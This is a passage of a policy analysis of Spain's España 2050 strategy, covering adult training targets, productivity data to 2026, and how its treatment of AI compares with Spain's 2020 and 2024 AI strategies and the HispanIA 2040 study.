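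About half of public training money came from contributions that companies pay for each worker, so it fell in recessions, when more people needed to retrain. The Office wanted the state budget to cover the shortfall in bad years. This is one of the most practical ideas in the chapter, because it corrects a specific fault and doesn't depend on a forecast about technology. The Office also suggested training vouchers, like France's personal training account or Singapore's SkillsFuture.

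| | 2015–2019 or latest | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | EU-8 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending on training within active employment policies (% of GDP) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Adults who train each year | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 51% |
| Unemployed people with recent training | 32% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| Firms with 10–49 workers that train staff | 51% | 60% | 70% | 75% | no figure |

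Spain's GDP was about 1.2 trillion euros in 2019, so the 2030 spending target equals roughly 3 billion euros a year, more than twice the starting level. Spain's Recovery Plan set aside a total of over 2.4 billion euros for training, which would cover the increase for less than two years, so the ordinary budget would have to fund a lasting increase.

España 2050 aims for 90% of adults to train each year by 2050, although the Office had criticised the European Commission for using a similar measure. The Office objected that this measure counts a single lecture the same as a master's degree, and said that what matters is whether training updates people's skills.

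### Does adult training work?

España 2050 cites studies that link adult training to productivity gains of 5% to 30%, and others that link it to higher pay and better chances of finding work. One Dutch study, by Allen and de Grip, found that retraining made workers 11% less likely to lose their jobs. The chapter's evidence on unemployed people comes from research from Germany and a 2018 review of labour-market programmes by Card, Kluve and Weber.

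Good training can clearly help. But employers tend to train the people they expect to keep, so trained workers would have had some of their advantage without the course. Most of the evidence also comes from countries with better training systems than Spain's. In 2016, more than half of the adults in Spain who had taken a course felt it had neither helped them find a job nor improved their work.

The Office sensibly proposed a public evaluation of every publicly funded course, comparing participants with similar people who didn't take it. Spain would need those results to know whether spending 0.40% of GDP was worthwhile.

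The chapter's estimates for the whole economy are modest. Cutting early school leaving from 17% to 3% might raise labour productivity by 7.7% to 11.1%, and the top figure assumes that everyone kept in education earns a degree. Bringing the population's education close to EU-8 levels would add about 0.2 points a year to growth in income per head. This would close about two-thirds of the gap between the upper baseline and the reform scenario, but less than a fifth of the gap between the lower baseline and that scenario. By the Office's own estimates, education and training could not produce the 50% gain without large improvements in how firms operate.

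### Productivity and AI by 2026

Those improvements were hard to find in the figures for 2026. *Descomposición del ciclo económico en España hasta el cuarto trimestre de 2026* (Boscá, Doménech and colleagues, 2026) puts Spain's output per hour at about 74% of the level in eight reference EU countries, with no appreciable progress in eighteen years. That level isn't directly comparable with the 79% implied by the 42 and 53 euros in Challenge 1, so the trend is more useful.

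A constant gap means that productivity has grown about as fast in Spain as in the eight countries. Spanish growth has been slow, though, at 0.6% a year over three decades, according to an ICER report covered in Libre Mercado's *El ICER alerta que la productividad laboral en España apenas crece* (2026). At that rate, output per hour would rise from 42 euros in 2019 to about 45 in 2030, so Spain would almost meet its target of 46 without changing anything. To get from 45 euros to 63 by 2050, productivity would have to grow by about 1.7% a year, nearly three times as fast.

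The economy as a whole did better than this suggests. Juan (2026), in *España crece más que sus socios europeos*, noted for the economics think tank Fedea that Spain was growing faster than its European partners. Boscá and colleagues found that income per head had moved moderately closer to that of the eight countries, and that unemployment had fallen to 10%, its lowest since 2008. But they traced the recent growth mainly to demand and credit, and questioned whether it could last. Spain has been catching up by employing more people, which will get harder as the working-age population shrinks.

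Productivity rose by 0.5% in the summer of 2026 and added half as much to growth as in 2024 and 2025, according to Europa Press' *La productividad crece un 0,5% en verano* (2026), which attributed the smaller contribution to declines in real estate and public administration. A single quarter is limited evidence, but it shows no boost from AI yet.

ICER found that Spanish growth still depended on the number of hours worked, and it backed AI as the way to change that, according to El Español's *La productividad encalla en España* (2026). In España 2050, the Office had expected much less from AI. A note to Challenge 1 cited studies projecting that AI would raise the GDP of southern European countries by 1% by 2030, or about 0.1% a year over a decade. AI has since become far more capable than those studies could have assumed, so the potential gain is probably larger. But most of the companies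 in the IESE survey, though prominent, were still at an early stage of using it.

If the Office's diagnosis is right, AI will raise productivity only if Spain also invests in digital skills, better management and firms large enough to reorganise their work around it. AI could spread more easily than earlier technologies, because a company with ten employees can rent much the same system as a bank, without an IT department or a large investment. But the company still needs someone who can tell when the system's answers are wrong, and small Spanish firms are the least likely to train their staff.

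## How does its treatment of AI compare with the 2020 National AI Strategy?

España 2050 treats AI as one of several technologies that will change Spanish work, and as a tool that could help the state run the labour market better. Spain's National AI Strategy (ENIA, from its Spanish initials), published five and a half months earlier, is a funded programme for developing AI and getting companies and public bodies to use it. ENIA covers AI itself in much more detail, while España 2050 gives more attention to the people who might lose their jobs. The Foresight Office brought the two subjects together in HispanIA 2040, a report published in January 2025.

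### AI in España 2050

Challenge 7 first mentions AI in a list of technologies that will spread in the coming decades, along with the Internet of Things (objects connected to a network), 5G, autonomous vehicles and advanced robotics. The Office did not separate AI's effect on jobs from the effects of the other four. To show that automation was reaching skilled work, it cited products already on sale, such as IBM Watson for medical diagnosis, Legal Robot for legal advice and Google's translator. Each did one kind of task, which may be why the Office expected machines to take over work one occupation at a time.

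AI has a smaller role in other chapters, as a warning system for students at risk of dropping out and as the source of a modest gain in GDP.

Under two proposals in Challenge 7, the government itself would use AI. In the more ambitious one, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia called for a state platform to connect every jobseeker in Spain with every vacancy, public or private. AI, large datasets and profiling algorithms, which sort people by their characteristics and prospects, would make the matching more efficient. The platform could start from the government's existing jobs website, the Portal Único de Empleo, and later join a similar one for the whole EU. Its data would also show which skills employers lacked.

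According to the chapter, public employment services had too little money, rarely used new technology to fill vacancies and did little to evaluate their own work. The Office wanted to automate paperwork so that staff at SEPE, the national employment service, could spend all their time on guidance. It also wanted more counsellors per unemployed person, so the automation was not meant to replace them.

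The platform was to work transparently and anonymously, to prevent discrimination by gender, age or race. Anonymity is a weak safeguard, because a program trained on past hiring can infer age from years of experience, or sex from a career break. And if the platform holds no data on age or sex, nobody can easily check whether it recommends worse jobs to women or older people. The chapter proposes sharing anonymised data on employment policies with researchers, which could help if the data included the algorithm's recommendations.

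Spain's Employment Act of February 2023 took up part of this idea. It entitles jobseekers to an individual profile and a personal plan, and it provides for SEPE to become the Spanish Employment Agency. These measures still fall far short of a single marketplace for every vacancy in the country. Such a marketplace would probably also have to meet the stricter rules that the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to recruitment AI, which it classes as high-risk.

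The other proposal was for labour inspectors to use AI to find suspicious patterns in large numbers of contracts, such as unjustified chains of very short ones. This use is more modest and practical. The authorities already hold the contract records, and a simple rule could pick out a worker with ten contracts at one company in a year. AI would be more useful for less obvious cases, such as a group of related companies that take turns hiring the same workers. An inspector would still have to decide whether the employer had a legitimate reason.

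Spain was already moving in this direction with a decree-law of January 2021, which allowed the inspectorate to issue infringement notices automatically, without an inspector's direct involvement. The labour reform of December 2021 then restricted temporary contracts, so such a tool would now do more good if it were used to detect permanent contracts that keep ending after a few weeks.

Challenge 7 also deals with who benefits when a company automates. The Office wanted collective agreements to cover new technology, and stronger protection for workers' privacy and data. It suggested that employees could invest in their company's robots and digital systems, as members of a cooperative might, and share in the productivity gains. Such a scheme would suit well-paid permanent staff best. Workers on low wages or short contracts have little to invest and may leave before the investment pays off.

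### What ENIA set out to do

Pedro Sánchez presented the National AI Strategy (ENIA) on 2 December 2020 with 600 million euros of public investment for 2021–2023, according to La Moncloa's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020). ESMARTCITY (2020) reported that the 2021 budget included 330 million euros for AI and the data economy, and that a public-private fund called Next Tech would add to the total. The strategy belonged to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, as ESMARTCITY notes, not to the prime minister's foresight unit. It was also tied to European money as component 16 of Spain's Recovery Plan, according to datos.gob.es' *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020).

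The full text, La Moncloa's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020), covers 2020–2025. Its seven objectives include excellent research, world leadership in AI tools for the Spanish language, skilled jobs, more productive companies and public trust. Newsbook (2022) counted 30 measures, grouped under six "axes":

- research and innovation
- digital skills and talent
- data and computing infrastructure
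- AI in companies
- AI in public administration
- ethics and law

The government thought Spain had good networks, strong research groups and a leading supercomputing centre, but too few companies ready to use them. In 2018, only 11.2% of small, medium-sized and large companies and 2.3% of the very smallest used big data. Spanish start-ups received only 3% of the private capital invested in EU AI start-ups between 2011 and mid-2018, compared with 13% for France and 55% for the United Kingdom, then a member.

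ENIA therefore offered companies grants to adopt AI and planned to strengthen a network of digital innovation hubs, where small firms could get advice, training and computing power and try technology before buying it. España 2050 proposed similar measures for digital technology in general, to address the same weakness in small firms.

The two documents differ widely on AI's economic effect. ENIA includes a forecast that AI could add about 14 trillion euros to the world economy by 2030, more than a tenth of world output, and double growth rates by 2035. It gives no source for either figure. España 2050's figure was much lower, a 1% gain for southern Europe by 2030, and Spain's productivity data up to 2026 do not support the higher forecast.

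### Jobs, training and safeguards compared

| | España 2050 | ENIA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Study of nine long-term challenges | Programme to develop and spread AI |
| Period | To 2050 | 2020–2025 |
| Money | No budget of its own | 600 million euros for 2021–2023 |
| Effect on jobs | Some occupations disappear, others appear, most change | Emphasis on new skilled jobs |
| Training | At least a million workers a year, in any field | AI specialists, and digital skills for everyone |
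| AI in public services | Mainly job matching and labour inspection | Many areas, including health, justice and employment |
| Safeguards | Transparency and anonymity in job matching | Human supervision, traceable decisions, a digital rights charter |
| Numerical targets | 50, none for the use of AI | None in the measures on research, skills, data, companies or administration |

ENIA is weakest on job losses. Its chapter on skills refers to "technological transitions" in the labour market, but neither that chapter nor the one on companies estimates how many people might need to change jobs. In the public sector, software would take over repetitive tasks so that civil servants could do more valuable work. That may well happen, because civil servants have secure jobs. But a private company that gets a grant to automate its invoicing does not have to keep its clerks, so España 2050's proposals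 on retraining and social protection would matter much more to them than to civil servants.

The government concluded in ENIA that training in AI could make people more employable, noting that unemployment was 16% among people with upper secondary or vocational qualifications and 8% among graduates. These figures don't show this, because graduates differ from other workers in much more than their knowledge of technology. They also leave out adults with only compulsory schooling, the group that most worried the Foresight Office.

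The reskilling programmes that ENIA describes under the Recovery Plan were mainly for people in work, although the strategy also included plans for digital training for the unemployed. España 2050 proposed training both groups on the same courses. ENIA does more for specialists, with extra university and vocational places, a programme to attract foreign talent and easier recognition of foreign degrees. Spain needed these specialists, but they are a small part of the workforce.

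Both documents address inequality, but ENIA focuses mostly on unequal access to technology and to jobs in the field, whether between men and women, town and country, or people with and without digital skills. España 2050 also covers pay, insecure contracts and the loss of social protection when a job ends. Closing the digital divide would not be enough to solve these problems, because an office worker with excellent digital skills can still lose a job to software.

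ENIA is much stronger on safeguards than España 2050. Humans were to supervise AI systems continuously, and the people responsible had to be able to audit, evaluate and explain automated decisions. The government also planned an advisory council and a charter of digital rights. These rules would have improved España 2050's job-matching platform, because an audit could reveal discrimination that anonymity would hide. The two plans fitted together well, since one of ENIA's measures proposed using AI to improve employment and training policies.

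España 2050 gives this little attention and omits ENIA from its list of relevant government plans. Most of the drafting may have been finished by December 2020, but the same prime minister presented both documents within six months of each other, and a shared target for AI use in small firms would have been an obvious addition to España 2050's 50 targets.

### The 2024 AI Strategy

By May 2023, ENIA had 20 measures and an initial allocation of more than 500 million euros from the EU's recovery fund, according to a government progress report (Gobierno de España, 2023). A year later, the government approved a successor, the AI Strategy 2024, with 1.5 billion euros for 2024 and 2025 on top of the 600 million already mobilised (CASADOMO, 2024). If the money was spread evenly over each period, annual funding rose from 200 million to 750 million euros.

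The new strategy had three axes, down from ENIA's six. The first covered supercomputing, sustainable data storage, language models and talent. It included 90 million euros for new computing clusters to improve MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer in Barcelona. ENIA had already supported supercomputing and Spanish-language technology, but ChatGPT had appeared since then, and building language models now needed far more computing power than most universities or companies could afford.

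### HispanIA 2040

The Foresight Office worked with 12 experts on HispanIA 2040, which the government presented in Madrid on 20 January 2025, according to ESMARTCITY (2025). According to the project's web page, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia's *HispanIA 2040*, the 2024 strategy is about how to develop AI, while the new study is about what to use it for. The study looks at least 15 years ahead and takes España 2050 as its starting point. This time the Office took the national AI strategy into account. It also used ChatGPT and Copilot to look for topics and make the text clearer.

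By 2025, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia had become more optimistic about AI and work. In 2021 it had charted estimates of how many jobs were at high risk. Its *HispanIA 2040* (2025) estimated that AI could complement the jobs of up to 65% of workers. It also expected AI to help the middle classes, because people without specialist training could now program an app, manage invoices or sell online. España 2050, by contrast, had expected most jobs to require more complex technical knowledge.

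The 65% figure doesn't show that those jobs are safe. HispanIA 2040 also estimates average efficiency gains of up to 13% when sectors such as retail, consulting and transport use AI for writing and customer service. With a 13% gain, a company with 100 people on this work could serve 13% more customers or serve the same number with about 88 people. The choice depends on demand for its services, which the study's figure for complementary work doesn't measure. In the prologue, Sánchez acknowledged that ungoverned AI could destroy jobs and increase inequality.

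HispanIA 2040 also sets the target for AI use that España 2050 lacked:

| Firms with 10–249 employees | Latest figure | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 8.3% | 25% | 75% |
| Offer training in digital technology | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| Employ digital specialists | 15% | 22% | 30% |

Even if Spain met every target, at least 40% of these firms would use AI in 2040 without offering any digital training. That is a strange aim for an office that had blamed low productivity on poor skills. The share of firms with digital specialists had also been falling, from 20% in the previous decade.

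The Office also became more careful about AI in hiring. In España 2050 it was enthusiastic about algorithms that match people with jobs, but in HispanIA 2040 it asked whether people would be comfortable if the whole selection process depended on AI alone.

España 2050 makes its boldest judgement about general AI, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Sánchez wrote that this did not yet exist and probably would not this century, and called the delay good news because it left time to debate and legislate. The study's introduction attributes the forecast to most experts, which is too strong. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2116, so the forecasts depend heavily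 on the question asked.

The Office based its estimates on uses of AI that researchers had already tested, and accepted that AI might gain abilities within a few years that the study did not consider. This is a sound way to estimate what a hospital or school could gain now, but a poor basis for looking 15 years ahead. The study listed original scientific discovery among the abilities that AI might or might not acquire. Less than two years later, AI systems had proved several famous mathematical conjectures. General AI may still be some way off, but Spain should not assume it has the rest of the century to prepare.

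España 2050 argues that people will keep their place in the economy because they can always invent new and more sophisticated tasks, which technology will take a while to learn. This argument also depends on how long that takes. A worker can retrain and build a career on a new task if technology needs ten years to learn it, but if it needs only one, AI may be able to do the work before the first people finish retraining.
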